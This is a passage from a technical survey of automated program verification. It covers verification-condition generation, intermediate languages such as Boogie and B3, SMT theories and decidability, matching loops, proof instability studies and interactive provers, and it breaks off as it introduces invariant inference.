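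What does help is to get rid of the assignments first. The verifier puts the program into single-assignment form, in which a variable gets a new name each time it changes. Then x := x + 1 becomes x1 := x0 + 1. Since x1 never has any other value, the verifier can replace the assignment with "assume x1 = x0 + 1". Where two branches meet, each sets one more name to its own latest value. For example, "if x < 0 then x := −x; assert x ≥ 0" turns into:

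```
either  assume x0 < 0;   assume x1 = -x0;  assume x2 = x1
or      assume x0 >= 0;  assume x2 = x0
assert x2 >= 0
```

The verification condition is then:

```
if    (x0 < 0 and x1 = -x0 and x2 = x1)  or  (x0 >= 0 and x2 = x0)
then  x2 >= 0
```

The check now occurs once. In the original program that was impossible, because "x ≥ 0" was about −x after one branch and about x after the other. In the new one the branches change no variables, so x2 ≥ 0 means the same thing everywhere. Leino proves that the rearrangement is correct for exactly those statements that leave the state unchanged, and that the formula grows at most with the square of the size of this assignment-free program. (The ub' in the upper-bound example is a new name of this kind.)

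In *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs*, Barnett and Leino reduced the growth to linear. They divide the program into blocks and give each one a true-or-false variable, which is true if no run starting from that block goes wrong. The formula for a block refers to later blocks only through these variables, so each block's contents appear once, no matter how many paths lead to it. The method also works for programs that use "goto".

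### Intermediate languages

Few developers of verifiers implement all these steps from scratch. Most translate the source program into an intermediate verification language, a small language with constructs such as assert, assume and havoc, and let an existing tool generate the formulas.

Boogie is a widely used intermediate verification language. Leino's 2014 lecture shows how to translate fragments of Java, C#, Ada, Pascal and several other languages into it. The translation encodes the semantics of the source language. A division y / z becomes an assert that z is not 0, followed by the division. A Pascal variable that may lack a value gets an additional Boolean variable that records whether the program has set it. The fields of all C# objects become one large map from an object and a field name to a value. According to the Boogie reference manual, mathematical integers and fixed-width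 machine integers are separate types, so whoever writes the translation has to choose between them.

Why3's own language, WhyML, serves as an intermediate language for C, Java and Ada. Why3 can pass formulas to interactive provers as well as automatic ones. Viper has built-in permissions, so front-end developers don't have to encode separation logic themselves. B3 is the newest of the four, and its design draws on two decades of experience with Boogie.

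B3's generator works forwards through a procedure, keeping a list of everything it may assume so far and producing one formula for each check. For the two-line program from the opening section, the list grows to x > 10, y1 = x + 1 and z1 = 2 * y1, and the formula is that these three imply z1 > 22. At an "if", the generator goes through all the code that follows twice, once for each branch. This brings back the doubling, now in the number of formulas. In *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language*, Gladshtein and Leino (2026) accept the extra formulas because solvers perform more predictably on formulas of this kind.

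### A proof about the generator

An error in a generator could make a verifier accept a wrong program. Researchers have found soundness bugs in Dafny's verifier, for instance. Gladshtein and Leino therefore proved that if all the formulas B3's generator produces for any set of procedures that call only one another are valid, then every procedure in the set meets its contract.

Here, "meets its contract" is defined by a reference semantics in which a loop runs its body and then itself again, and a call is correct only if the called procedure's body is correct. The generator instead checks one arbitrary pass of a loop and uses only the contracts of called procedures. The theorem justifies both shortcuts, including the use of a recursive procedure's contract while verifying its own body. Gladshtein and Leino did most of the proof using a second semantics they defined, which is closer to the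 generator and treats a loop as correct if some suitable invariant exists. They then showed, in about 100 lines, that correctness under this semantics implies correctness under the reference semantics.

The theorem covers only partial correctness. The generator produces no formulas for a loop that runs forever and does nothing, so the theorem holds only if the semantics classifies that loop as correct. Proving termination requires adding checks on a measure in the translation to B3.

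The definitions, the generator and the proofs total about 4,700 lines of Dafny, of which about 3,000 are annotations and proofs. A person who had never done proofs in Dafny finished the work in four months. Frade and Pinto tentatively credit Homeier and Martin with the first verified generator, which handled a very simple language. Nezamabadi and colleagues used the HOL4 proof assistant to verify a generator for part of Dafny, together with a compiler. Their semantics is deterministic, so a new array starts with default values, whereas Dafny's reference manual allows arbitrary ones. B3's semantics allows arbitrary choices, which a verifier needs to describe a call by its contract alone.

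Several parts of the B3 tool remain unproved. The generator in the public release is a later version than the one in the proof, and it sends its formulas to the solver piece by piece. The proof leaves out axioms that users add, and a contradictory pair of axioms would make every formula valid. It also doesn't cover the translation from the source language to B3, or from B3 to the solver's input format. B3's integers are unbounded, so if a front end translated Java's (lo + hi) / 2 word for word, the formula for the midpoint program would be valid even though the program fails on large 32-bit numbers, and the theorem about the generator would still be true.

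## The logical theories and which of them can be decided

The formula "x < y implies x + 1 < y + 1" is true in ordinary arithmetic, but pure logic cannot prove it. Pure logic fixes only the meaning of "and", "not", "for all" and the equals sign, so a formula containing < and + is valid only if it is true under every reading of both symbols. If a + b meant b − a, for example, x + 1 would mean 1 − x, and the formula would be false for x = 2 and y = 3, because 2 is less than 3 but −1 is not less than −2.

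A theory rules out such readings, either by listing axioms or by specifying one particular structure, such as the integers with their usual order and addition. A formula is valid in a theory if it is true under every reading the theory allows, and satisfiable if it is true under at least one. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) notes that a formula is valid in a theory exactly when its negation is not satisfiable there, which is why Verus negates the conclusion in each query.

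SMT-LIB is an international initiative that since 2003 has maintained a catalogue of theories, an input language that most solvers accept, and a library that now holds more than 400,000 test formulas. It also defines "logics", each of which pairs a theory with a restriction on the formulas. The most common restriction is to leave out quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there is". A class of formulas is decidable if some procedure gives the right answer for every formula in the class after a finite time. A restricted class may be decidable when the larger class is not, and it often has a faster procedure.

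### What each theory models

These are the theories that matter most for programs. The running times are for a list of facts joined by "and". "Exponential" describes the worst case for known procedures, which are often much faster in practice.

| Theory | What it models | Decidable without quantifiers? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality with uninterpreted functions | Functions known only by name, such as len(a) | Yes | Polynomial |
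| Linear arithmetic, reals | Idealised fractions | Yes | Polynomial |
| Linear arithmetic, integers | Counters, indices, lengths | Yes | Exponential |
| Arithmetic with products, reals | Products of idealised fractions | Yes | Doubly exponential |
| Arithmetic with products, integers | Products of variables, such as y·q | No | No complete procedure exists |
| Arrays | Arrays, the heap | Yes | Exponential |
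| Bit-vectors | Fixed-width machine integers | Yes | Exponential; multiplication is especially slow |
| Datatypes | Records, lists, trees | Yes | Exponential |
| Floating point | Machine fractions | Yes | Exponential; usually slower than bit-vectors |

The only guaranteed property of an uninterpreted function is that equal inputs give equal outputs. This can be enough to prove something about the function. *SMT Theories*, a guide to cvc5, one of the main solvers, gives an example which assumes that applying f to x three times gives x, and that applying it five times also gives x. The first three of the five applications return x, so the remaining two must also turn x into x. A third application then gives f(x), but three applications give x, so f(x) = x for any f that meets both assumptions.

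The theory of arrays has two operations. store(a, i, v) is the array a with v at position i, and select(a, j) reads position j. The assignment a[i] := v becomes a1 = store(a, i, v), and reading position j of a1 gives v if i = j and the old element otherwise. These arrays have an element at every index, including −1, so the verifier has to check array bounds separately.

Datatypes are values built from constructors, such as a tree made of a number and two smaller trees. In this theory, no tree is its own left subtree. Bit-vectors and floating-point numbers have finitely many values, so in principle a procedure could try them all, but two 64-bit variables have 2^128 combinations.

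### Where decidability ends

Linear arithmetic allows 2·y, which is y + y, but not the product of two variables. Allowing such products over the integers makes the problem undecidable, because in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution. A procedure exists for the reals, but it can take doubly exponential time. The division program from the opening section has the invariant x = r + y·q, which multiplies two integer variables, so proving it involves formulas from the undecidable class. A solver can still prove it by multiplying out y·(q + 1). cvc5 and other solvers handle integer products with heuristics that succeed on many formulas and stop without an answer on others.

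Quantifiers are less predictable. Linear integer arithmetic remains decidable with them, and so does real arithmetic with products. The theory of arrays does not. Neither does linear integer arithmetic with an uninterpreted function m, because two quantified axioms are enough to make m multiplication:

```
for all x:     m(x, 0) = 0
for all x, y:  m(x, y + 1) = m(x, y) + x
```

Most verifiers nevertheless send their solvers formulas of this kind. The invariant of upper_bound, for example, begins with "for all j".

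In first-order logic without built-in arithmetic, every valid formula has a finite proof, which a systematic search will eventually find, but on an invalid formula the search may never end (Elad and Shoham, 2026, *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property*). *Combination of disjoint theories*, by Fontaine, Merz and Weidenbach, shows that a procedure can still prove every valid formula when the added theory is decidable and shares no symbols with the first-order axioms. The upper_bound invariant does not meet that condition, because it uses ≤ and a[j] inside one quantified formula. When quantified formulas mix integer arithmetic and functions freely, no procedure can find a proof of every valid formula.

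### Combining theories by exchanging equalities

Even a short verification condition usually mixes theories. In the last case of the upper_bound proof, k is the position where the invariant supposedly fails and u is the new bound. The solver has to refute four facts:

```
i <= k
k < i + 1
a[i] <= u
a[k] > u
```

Verus models the vector's elements with an uninterpreted function. A procedure for arithmetic cannot refute these facts alone, because it has no rule that connects a[i] with a[k]. A procedure for uninterpreted functions has that rule but none for ≤. In 1979 Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen published a method for combining such procedures. It first introduces new variables, p = a[i] and q = a[k], so that each fact belongs to only one theory. The procedures then exchange equalities between variables:

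```
Arithmetic:  i <= k,  k < i + 1             so  k = i
Functions:   p = a[i],  q = a[k],  k = i    so  p = q
Arithmetic:  p <= u,  q > u,  p = q         contradiction
```

If neither procedure finds a contradiction and no new equalities turn up, the answer is "sat".

The textbook chapter *Deciding a Combination of Theories* gives four conditions for this method of combining theories: the formulas have no quantifiers, each theory has its own decision procedure, the theories share no symbols except equality, and each theory has infinitely many values. Some restrictions are unavoidable because a combination of two decidable theories can be undecidable.

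The chapter also shows that the method can give a wrong answer when a theory allows only finitely many values. Suppose the theory of f allows only two values, and the facts are f(x) ≠ f(y), g(x) ≠ g(z) and g(y) ≠ g(z). Together, these facts require x, y and z to have three different values, which is impossible. But the procedure for f finds its own fact satisfiable, the procedure for g finds the other two satisfiable, and there is no equality to exchange, so the method wrongly answers "sat". According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, fixed-width bit-vectors do not meet the requirement of allowing infinitely many values, while equality, linear arithmetic and arrays do. Extended versions of the method also exchange the minimum number of values that each part needs.

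The procedures need a further step for integers. If x is an integer and 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, then x = 1 or x = 2, but neither equality follows by itself. If p is true of x and false of both 1 and 2, they have to try the two cases separately to find the contradiction.

Exchanging every possible equality can overwhelm a solver. Sundance, the solver by Shah and colleagues, waits until the arithmetic procedure has found values for all the variables, then provisionally treats terms with the same value as equal. It adds the case split "x < y or x = y or x > y" only if treating them as equal causes a conflict.

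### Ideal numbers or machine numbers

The theory has to match the semantics of the programming language. The formula "x < y implies x + 1 < y + 1" is valid for integers and for real numbers. For signed 32-bit integers that wrap around, it fails when x is 0 and y is 2,147,483,647, because y + 1 is then −2,147,483,648. For 64-bit floating-point numbers, it fails when x is 0 and y is 10^−20, because both sums round to 1. Other formulas, such as "x ≤ 2,147,483,647", are valid for signed 32-bit integers but not for unbounded ones.

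The absolute-value program in the previous section needed no precondition because its variables were unbounded integers. In 32 bits, negating −2,147,483,648 gives the same number because its positive counterpart doesn't fit, so the postcondition y ≥ 0 fails for this input. Modeling the variables as bit-vectors exposes this error. Bit-vectors also handle operations on individual bits, which integer arithmetic models badly. The cvc5 guide has a version of absolute value with no "if", (x xor s) − s, where s is −1 for negative x and 0 otherwise. For x = −5, the xor flips every bit and gives 4, and 4 − (−1) is 5. A solver can prove that this formula matches the ordinary version on all 2^32 inputs.

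A common compromise is to use unbounded integers and add a check after each operation that the result fits the machine type. If every check succeeds, no number wraps round, so the integer proof applies to the real program. This does not work for code that wraps on purpose, such as many hash functions. Most of the queries that Shah and colleagues studied used only the fast theories. Excluding all queries with bit-vectors, products of integer variables or strings left 91.3% of a set of Verus queries, 93.0% of those from Dafny and 97.1% of those from F*, another verification language.

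Fractions have no equally simple compromise, because most floating-point operations round. A solver's real arithmetic is exact, so a proof that uses it may not hold on a machine that rounds. Using the floating-point theory, cvc5 finds three numbers for which multiplying two and adding the third gives a different result when rounded once at the end than when rounded after each operation. Neural network verifiers must also use either exact or rounded arithmetic.

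### Axioms that the verifier adds

Verifiers often define sequences, maps and sets using uninterpreted functions and their own axioms. One axiom is that the length of two joined sequences is the sum of their lengths. In an example from *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada, 2025), a solver can use this axiom to prove that joining a sequence of more than 10 elements to one of more than 20 gives a sequence of more than 30. The map that represents memory also needs axioms, so that a solver can prove that a write changes the value at one location and leaves the others unchanged.

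These axioms had better be consistent. In June 2008, Dafny's axioms for sequences included two that amounted to this, leaving out the parts about types:

```
for all s:           len(s) >= 0
for all s, i, v, n:  len(build(s, i, v, n)) = n
```

The function build was meant to return a sequence of length n with v at position i, but nothing required n to be non-negative. If n is −1, the second axiom gives a sequence of length −1, while the first requires its length to be at least 0, so no interpretation of len and build satisfies both. The axioms remain unsatisfiable whatever program facts and negated conclusion are added to them. "Unsat" is therefore always the correct answer, and the verifier would count even 0 = 1 as proved.

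Dafny's developers took over a year to find this error. Bugariu, Ter-Gabrielyan and Müller (2021) explain in *Identifying Overly Restrictive Matching Patterns in SMT-based Program Verifiers (extended version)* why giving the solver the axioms alone does not reveal it. The solver applies a quantified axiom only when a matching term already appears in the formula, and here none did. Their tool constructs such terms, in this case a build with length −1, and so exposes the contradiction. Adding a precondition on n to the second axiom fixes the error.

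Bugariu and colleagues also describe a contradiction that was deliberately left in place. At the solver's level, Boogie's axioms for maps allow a proof that two different types, such as Booleans and integers, are equal. Boogie's type system prevents the terms that would trigger this proof, so the tool is sound with its usual solver settings. It might accept an incorrect program if used with a solver that applies axioms differently.

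The safest way to show that axioms are consistent is to find one interpretation that makes them all true. Ordinary finite lists provide one for axioms about sequences. Showing consistency is harder when a verifier generates new axioms for each program, because the argument must cover every axiom it might generate. Assuming fewer axioms also reduces the risk of inconsistency. Dafny takes all its basic facts about collections as axioms, whereas Verus assumes a few and proves the rest from them. Bai and colleagues supplied proved lemmas for 49 of the Dafny facts that Verus leaves out by default, and users can import them as needed.

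### Staying inside a decidable fragment

A verifier can avoid undecidable formulas by restricting what its users write. Padon, Losa and colleagues (2017) did this in *Paxos Made EPR* with Ivy, a verifier for network protocols. Paxos is a family of protocols by which unreliable computers agree on one value. EPR (effectively propositional logic) is a decidable fragment of first-order logic.

To check whether a formula is in this version of EPR, one draws an arrow from type A to type B for every function from A to B and every statement of the form "for each A there is a B". The formula is allowed only if the arrows form no cycle. For example, a quorum is a set of nodes (computers) large enough to decide, such as a majority. "Any two quorums have a node in common" gives an arrow from quorums to nodes, which creates no cycle by itself. "Each node has a next node" gives an arrow from nodes back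 to nodes, which is a cycle. Starting from a node n, one could then write next(n), next(next(n)) and so on forever. Without cycles there are finitely many such terms, so a solver can replace each "for all" with a finite list of cases. Any counterexample is also finite, so the user can inspect it.

Ivy's users cannot use built-in arithmetic. The Paxos protocol numbers its rounds, but the proof depends only on their order, so Padon and colleagues replaced the numbers with four axioms for a total order. The natural numbers satisfy these axioms, so anything proved from them also holds for numbered rounds.

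On models that met the restriction, Ivy's solver, Z3, checked the main proof for each of six Paxos variants in an average of 1.0 to 4.7 seconds, with no timeouts. On the original models, which did not meet it, Z3 did not finish for any variant. Even when the researchers limited ordinary Paxos to two values and sixteen rounds, nine of ten runs reached the 300-second limit.

Keeping formulas in EPR takes extra work from the user. To break a cycle, the user defines a new relation that stands for a "there is" statement and rewrites the protocol and invariant to use it. For example, "node n has left round r" can stand for "there is a later round that n has joined". Ivy checks these rewrites, but the user has to come up with them. For Stoppable Paxos, a variant that can shut itself down, the published rule for proposing values led to formulas outside EPR. The team found no easy rewrite, so they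 verified a more permissive rule instead. Their proofs cover the protocol designs, not the programs that run them.

*Inferring Invariants with Quantifier Alternations* (2021) notes that two formulas in EPR may fall outside it when joined by "and". For example, "each quorum has a node" and "each node has a quorum" are both acceptable alone, but together they form a cycle, which EPR does not allow.

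Bai and colleagues argue that decidable fragments often keep developers from writing programs and specifications in the most natural way, which is why most program verifiers accept undecidable logic. To loosen this restriction, Elad and Shoham prove that some fragments remain decidable even when there are functions from one type to itself, under conditions that involve an order on that type. "Every element has a larger one" is true only in infinite structures, so a solver that lists only finite counterexamples would never find a structure that satisfies it. Elad and Shoham describe infinite structures with finitely many formulas about integers or strings, which a program can check. Their software for exploring such structures is so far a proof of concept.

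## How the automatic prover searches and how it fails

Most program verifiers send their solvers formulas that no procedure can decide in general. An SMT solver has reliable procedures for checking a list of simple facts about numbers or equalities, but it must also choose which cases to try first and which values to substitute into each "for all" statement. It uses rules of thumb to make these choices, and most failed proofs result from the choices it makes.

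### One formula from start to finish

The query for the upper_bound function, which asks whether a pass through the loop preserves the invariant, contains these facts:

```
0 <= i < len(a)
for all j:  0 <= j < i  implies  a[j] <= ub
ub' = (a[i] if a[i] > ub, otherwise ub)
not (for all j:  0 <= j < i + 1  implies  a[j] <= ub')
```

The last line is the negated conclusion. Shah and colleagues explain which part of their solver, Sundance, carries out each step of the refutation. Z3 and cvc5 have similar parts.

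If a statement is not true for all j, it fails for at least one. The solver uses k to name one such value and adds the facts 0 ≤ k, k < i + 1 and a[k] > ub'. Logicians call this step skolemization.

Now the solver has to apply the invariant to k. The invariant covers infinitely many values of j, so the solver cannot try them all. Verus therefore attaches a pattern to it, in this case a[j]. Whenever a term of that form turns up, the solver adds a copy of the invariant for that particular j, called an instance. The term a[k] has just turned up, so the solver adds "0 ≤ k < i implies a[k] ≤ ub". (The term a[i] matches too, but its instance is useless because i < i is false.)

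The remaining work needs no quantifiers. A SAT solver, which searches for true/false assignments, treats each comparison as a variable without any inner meaning. The three facts about k have to be true. The SAT solver then guesses whether k < i and whether a[i] > ub, and each guess determines other values. If k < i is true, for example, the instance makes a[k] ≤ ub true. The procedures for arithmetic and equality check whether the chosen comparisons can all be true together. Here they never can:

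| k < i? | a[i] > ub? | ub' is | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | a[i] | a[k] ≤ ub < a[i] = ub' < a[k] |
| yes | no | ub | a[k] ≤ ub = ub' < a[k] |
| no | yes | a[i] | a[k] = a[i] = ub' < a[k] |
| no | no | ub | a[k] = a[i] ≤ ub = ub' < a[k] |

The last two rows use the exchange of equalities from the previous section, which gives k = i and then a[k] = a[i]. The procedure for equality, called congruence closure, groups terms that are known to be equal. When two groups merge, it looks for applications of the same function whose arguments have become equal.

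A procedure that finds a contradiction reports which comparisons caused it. For the first row these are a[k] ≤ ub, a[i] > ub, ub' = a[i] and a[k] > ub'. The SAT solver then learns a clause that requires at least one of the four to be false. The clause does not include k < i, so it rules out this combination everywhere in the search. Together with the clause from the second row, it shows that a[k] ≤ ub is false whatever a[i] is. So k < i is false as well, and the solver never returns to that half of the search. After the last row no assignment is left, so the answer is "unsat".

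### Patterns that match too little or too much

The pattern a[j] produced one useful instance and one useless one. Other patterns do much worse. In an example from Bai and colleagues, every element of a sequence s is even, and the user wants to prove that s[3] mod 2 is 0:

```
for all i:  0 <= i < len(s)  implies  is_even(s[i])      pattern is_even(s[i])
assert s[3] mod 2 = 0
```

The proof fails, although the claim follows directly from the definition of is_even. The pattern matches only terms such as is_even(s[3]), and the formula contains only s[3]. The proof succeeds with the pattern s[i]. The user could also keep the original pattern and first assert is_even(s[3]), which adds the missing term to the formula. Many hints in verified programs serve only to add such terms.

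Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, give an example of the opposite problem:

```
for all x:  f(x + 1) > f(x)      pattern f(x)
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

The term f(0) matches and produces the instance f(1) > f(0). This instance contains f(1), which matches in turn. Three instances give f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, which contradicts the last line. Without the last line there is no contradiction to find, and the solver can go on to f(4), f(5) and so on forever, which is called a matching loop.

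To stop such loops, solvers limit the depth of a chain of instances. Terms in the original formula have depth 0, and a term created by an instance is one level deeper than the term that triggered that instance. In the example, a limit of 3 is just enough. Some statements produce instances faster. Suppose the formula also contains "for all x: f(f(x)) > f(x + 2) > f(x)", again with the pattern f(x). Each instance creates two new terms that match the pattern, so the number of instances doubles with every level. The verifier can keep these chains short by counting each use of this statement as three levels.

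The term f(2) then has two possible depths. The statement that adds more depth per step reaches it in one step, at depth 3, and the other reaches it in two steps, at depth 2. If the solver records 2, it can take one more step, to f(3), and find the contradiction, but if it records 3, it has reached the limit and gives up. Z3 used to record one or the other depending on the order of its search, so the same formula could get either answer.

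### What the three answers tell the user

"Unsat" means that the verification condition is valid. "Sat" means that some assignment makes the assumptions true and the conclusion false. The program may still be correct in that case, because a called procedure's contract may allow results that the procedure never returns, such as m = 8 in the earlier upper_bound example.

When a formula contains quantifiers, the solver rarely returns "sat". It may find an assignment that passes every check and have no more instances to add. But it has tested each "for all" on only a few values, and some other value might rule the assignment out. Verifiers typically switch off the methods that try to settle this, so the solver returns "unknown" or runs until the time limit.

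A failed proof often comes without a genuine counterexample. The program may be wrong, the invariant may be too weak, or the solver may have missed an instance. The forum post *Found a bug with GNATProve/Spark when using protected objects* gives an example from SPARK, a verifiable subset of the Ada language. The verifier reported that a pointer access "might fail", and its only explanation was "provers gave up before completing the proof".

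The time a query takes to fail can suggest why it failed. In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues studied queries that sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. In their Verus queries, about 43% of failures came within one second, hardly any between one and ten seconds, and the rest at the ten-second limit. Queries from Dafny and F* showed a similar split, with a median of 4,587 instances in the quick failures and 270,396 in the timeouts. The quick failures apparently lacked a needed instance, so an extra assertion may help. In the timeouts, the solver probably produced too many irrelevant instances, and the better remedy is to hide definitions that the proof does not need.

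### Harmless changes that break proofs

Renaming a variable or swapping two lemmas does not change what a formula means, but it can change which case the solver tries first and which instances it creates first, so a proof that took a second may time out. This is called proof instability. It does not make a verifier unsound, because an "unsat" for one version of a formula is correct for every equivalent version. But developers have to repair proofs of correct code, sometimes code that a colleague wrote.

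Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured how often this happens. They collected 17,043 queries from six verification projects and made variants of each by shuffling the assertions, renaming the symbols, or changing the solver's random seed. They tested 60 variants of each kind, with a limit of 60 seconds. Roughly speaking, they counted a query as unstable if between 5% and 95% of its variants succeeded.

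On the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The worst project, a security monitor called Komodo, reached 5.0%. These figures probably understate what developers experience, since they come from finished projects whose authors had already fixed the most troublesome proofs. Allowing 150 seconds instead of 60 made little difference.

Solver upgrades often made queries less stable. Between two versions of Z3, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Zhou and colleagues searched the 1,453 code changes between those versions for the ones responsible, and found that two small changes accounted for 192 of the 285. Both affected how Z3 orders the parts of an "or".

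A second version of Komodo keeps to a decidable fragment. Only 0.52% of its queries were unstable, against 4.27% for the comparable part of the Dafny version. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the fragment may not explain the whole difference in stability.

In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (October 2026), Evans, Hansen and Shorter studied other uses of SMT solvers. Their queries came from bounded model checking (which explores a program's behaviour up to a fixed number of steps), symbolic execution (which follows a program's paths with symbols in place of inputs), and the annual SMT solver competition. They ran about 60,000 shuffled versions in all. They called a query unstable if the standard deviation of its solving times was at least their mean or, where some runs hit the time limit, if the share that finished was neither very low nor very high.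 They called a query "difficult" if at least one of the two solvers had timed out on it.

| Source of queries | Solver | Unstable, random sample | Unstable, difficult queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | cvc5 | 6% | 9% |
| | Z3 | 8% | 29% |
| Symbolic execution | cvc5 | 9% | 7% |
| | Z3 | 0% | 1% |
| Competition | cvc5 | 6% | 12% |
| | Z3 | 5% | 14% |

The definition differs from Mariposa's, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they show that instability is not limited to Dafny and similar tools. Among queries that always finished, the slower ones tended to vary more in running time, even relative to their average. In some cases, one order took almost no time, while the original took nearly 16 minutes.

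### Repairing unstable proofs

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024), in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, compared the full queries that verifiers send to the solver with the assertions that Z3 had used in a successful proof. In a typical query, 96% to 99.9% of the assertions were irrelevant to the proof. When the researchers deleted the irrelevant assertions, 78% of 545 unstable queries became stable.

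That works only after a proof exists. For new queries, a filter called Shake estimates each axiom's relevance from shared symbols. It starts with the symbols in the goal, selects the axioms that mention them, adds the symbols of those axioms, and repeats. It selects a quantified axiom only after all the symbols in one of the axiom's patterns have appeared. Axioms that take many rounds to reach are probably irrelevant, so Shake drops them. This reduced instability by 29% on Z3 and 41% on cvc5.

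The Cazamariposas tool repairs unstable queries one at a time. It compares a successful variant of a query with a failed one and looks for quantified statements with far too many or too few instances in the failed run. Then it edits the query, for example by replacing a "for all" with only the instances that the successful proof used, and tests whether the result is stable. These edits are sound because they add no assumptions. The tool repaired 431 of 615 unstable queries, 375 of them with a single edit, although a typical query in the largest group had almost 6,000 quantified formulas. In one Verus proof, the instability came from a function in an unrelated package, which the developer had missed when trying to stabilise the proof. The tool repairs the solver's formula, so developers still have to make the corresponding change in the source code.

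Solvers themselves cause some of the instability. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues traced 11 unstable queries to their causes by hand. Six were due to three bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings, and three to misunderstandings about how Z3 treats patterns. One of the queries with unsuitable settings, from a lemma listing powers of 2 up to 2^64, succeeded or failed depending on the random seed until they raised the depth limit. They conjecture that most instability in practice comes from fixable engineering problems rather than from undecidability. Their evidence is thin, because they studied only 11 queries and did not choose them systematically. Each query took several days of expert work.

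Their later work on depth supports the conjecture better. Since version 5.0, Z3 has recorded the smallest depth it has found for each term. Cebeci and colleagues tested this change on 100 versions of each of 55 queries. The number of "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts, the more common kind of instability, fell only from 1,813 to 1,779.

### A smaller solver

Causes like these are hard to find in Z3, which has 519,367 lines of code, or cvc5, which has 358,294. Sundance, a solver that Shah and colleagues released in 2026, has 13,612 lines. It supports only the features that program verifiers commonly use, relies on few rules of thumb, and takes its SAT solver from another project. It also writes a certificate for every "unsat" answer.

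The table gives the share of queries each solver proved within 60 seconds. It covers only queries in theories that Sundance supports, and its Verus queries are ones the developers set aside while building Sundance.

| Solver | Verus | Dafny | F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundance | 90.2% | 73.7% | 56.7% |
| cvc5, writing proofs | 95.3% | 69.8% | 54.9% |
| Alt-Ergo | 82.8% | 70.4% | 59.3% |
| Z3, writing proofs | 97.7% | 66.5% | 97.7% |
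| Z3, no proofs | 99.8% | 98.0% | 97.8% |

Z3's lead comes partly from the test itself. Every query comes from a project that people had verified with Z3, and if Z3 had failed, the developer would have rewritten the code or the proof until Z3 succeeded. The verifiers' patterns and settings are also tuned to Z3. Still, Z3 has better methods for very large queries. In one F* project, where the median query is 14 megabytes, Z3 proved 96.8% of the queries and Sundance proved 25.6%.

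### Choosing how much to automate

Verus gives the solver fewer facts about collections than Dafny does, so it responds faster, but its users must supply more hints. Bai and colleagues let developers import extra proved facts for a module, a function or a single proof step. When a proof succeeds, Verus lists the imported facts that it probably used, and the developer can drop the rest.

To measure the trade-off, they imported the 49 missing Dafny facts everywhere in four projects. They first removed every assertion that the proofs did not need, which was more than half of them. With the extra facts, between 2.0% and 8.6% of the remaining assertions became unnecessary. About 2% of functions took at least twice as long to verify, and one went from 3.5 to 43.6 seconds. The gain is small for the added verification time, which suggests importing such facts only where a proof needs them.

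*Managing the Proof Context in SPARK* (Dross, Huguet and Kanig, 2026) describes similar controls, some automatic and some manual. A prover upgrade can also break proofs of unchanged code. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), Ochem recalls proving some memory-copying code in SPARK seven years earlier. The code was unchanged and still correct, but the latest prover could no longer prove it. Ochem expected the repair to take several days of adjusting assertions and time limits, and left it undone for years until an AI agent did it in about an hour. Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. In 2026, a Z3 upgrade also broke proofs in Verus's standard library and tests and in six other projects.

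### Interactive provers

Pattern matching cannot prove some simple truths. Suppose again that f(0) > 0 and that f(x + 1) > f(x) for all x, and that the goal is now f(n) > 0 for every natural number n. The solver assumes there is a counterexample c, with f(c) ≤ 0, and generates f(1) > f(0), f(2) > f(1) and so on. However many instances it adds, c could be larger than any number it has reached. The proof needs induction, and SMT solvers do little of it on their own.

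In an interactive prover, a person directs the proof and the program checks each step. This is the proof in Lean:

```
theorem all_positive (f : Nat → Int) (h0 : f 0 > 0)
    (h : ∀ x, f (x + 1) > f x) : ∀ n, f n > 0 := by
  intro n
  induction n with
  | zero => exact h0
  | succ n ih => have step := h n; omega
```

The word "induction" splits the goal into two cases. For zero, the assumption h0 is enough. For n + 1, the user may assume that f(n) > 0, supplies the one instance needed, f(n + 1) > f(n), and leaves the arithmetic to an automatic procedure called omega. If a step fails, Lean displays the remaining goal, which is much more helpful than the answer "unknown". New versions of Lean or its libraries can also break proofs, but the user can see which step broke.

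These provers also have richer logics, so users can state and prove theorems about all functions or all programs. Lean accepts a proof only after its kernel, a small program, has checked it. Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels that can check the proof again. Isabelle, another widely used interactive prover, also has a small kernel. It can pass a goal to automatic provers, including SMT solvers, and then rebuild the proof they find in steps that its kernel accepts.

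Interactive proof takes a lot of human work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes "enormous human effort", though it also reports that an AI agent wrote 7,800 lines of proof in four days. Many projects therefore use interactive steps only where automation fails. The developers of vWasm, a verified compiler that confines untrusted WebAssembly code, did this in F*, using its interactive features to rewrite the formulas in their hardest proofs by hand before the SMT solver received them. The proofs were stable with the hand-rewritten formulas, but not with the original formulas or fully simplified ones. In Mariposa's tests, almost none of vWasm's 1,755 queries were unstable on any version of Z3.

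## Writing specifications, invariants and proofs

A better solver does not help a programmer who has no invariant to give it. The verifier checks invariants and proof hints, so a wrong one only wastes time. This makes writing them suitable work for an unreliable author, such as a language model. Writing specifications is riskier because the verifier cannot check that a specification expresses what its author meant, so it can accept a program with a faulty one without warning.

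### Finding invariants

A method called Houdini starts from a list of guesses and uses the verifier to remove the bad ones. Suppose the list for the division program, with x ≥ 0 and y > 0, is this:

```
r >= 0
r = x
q = 0
q <= 1
x = r + y*q
```

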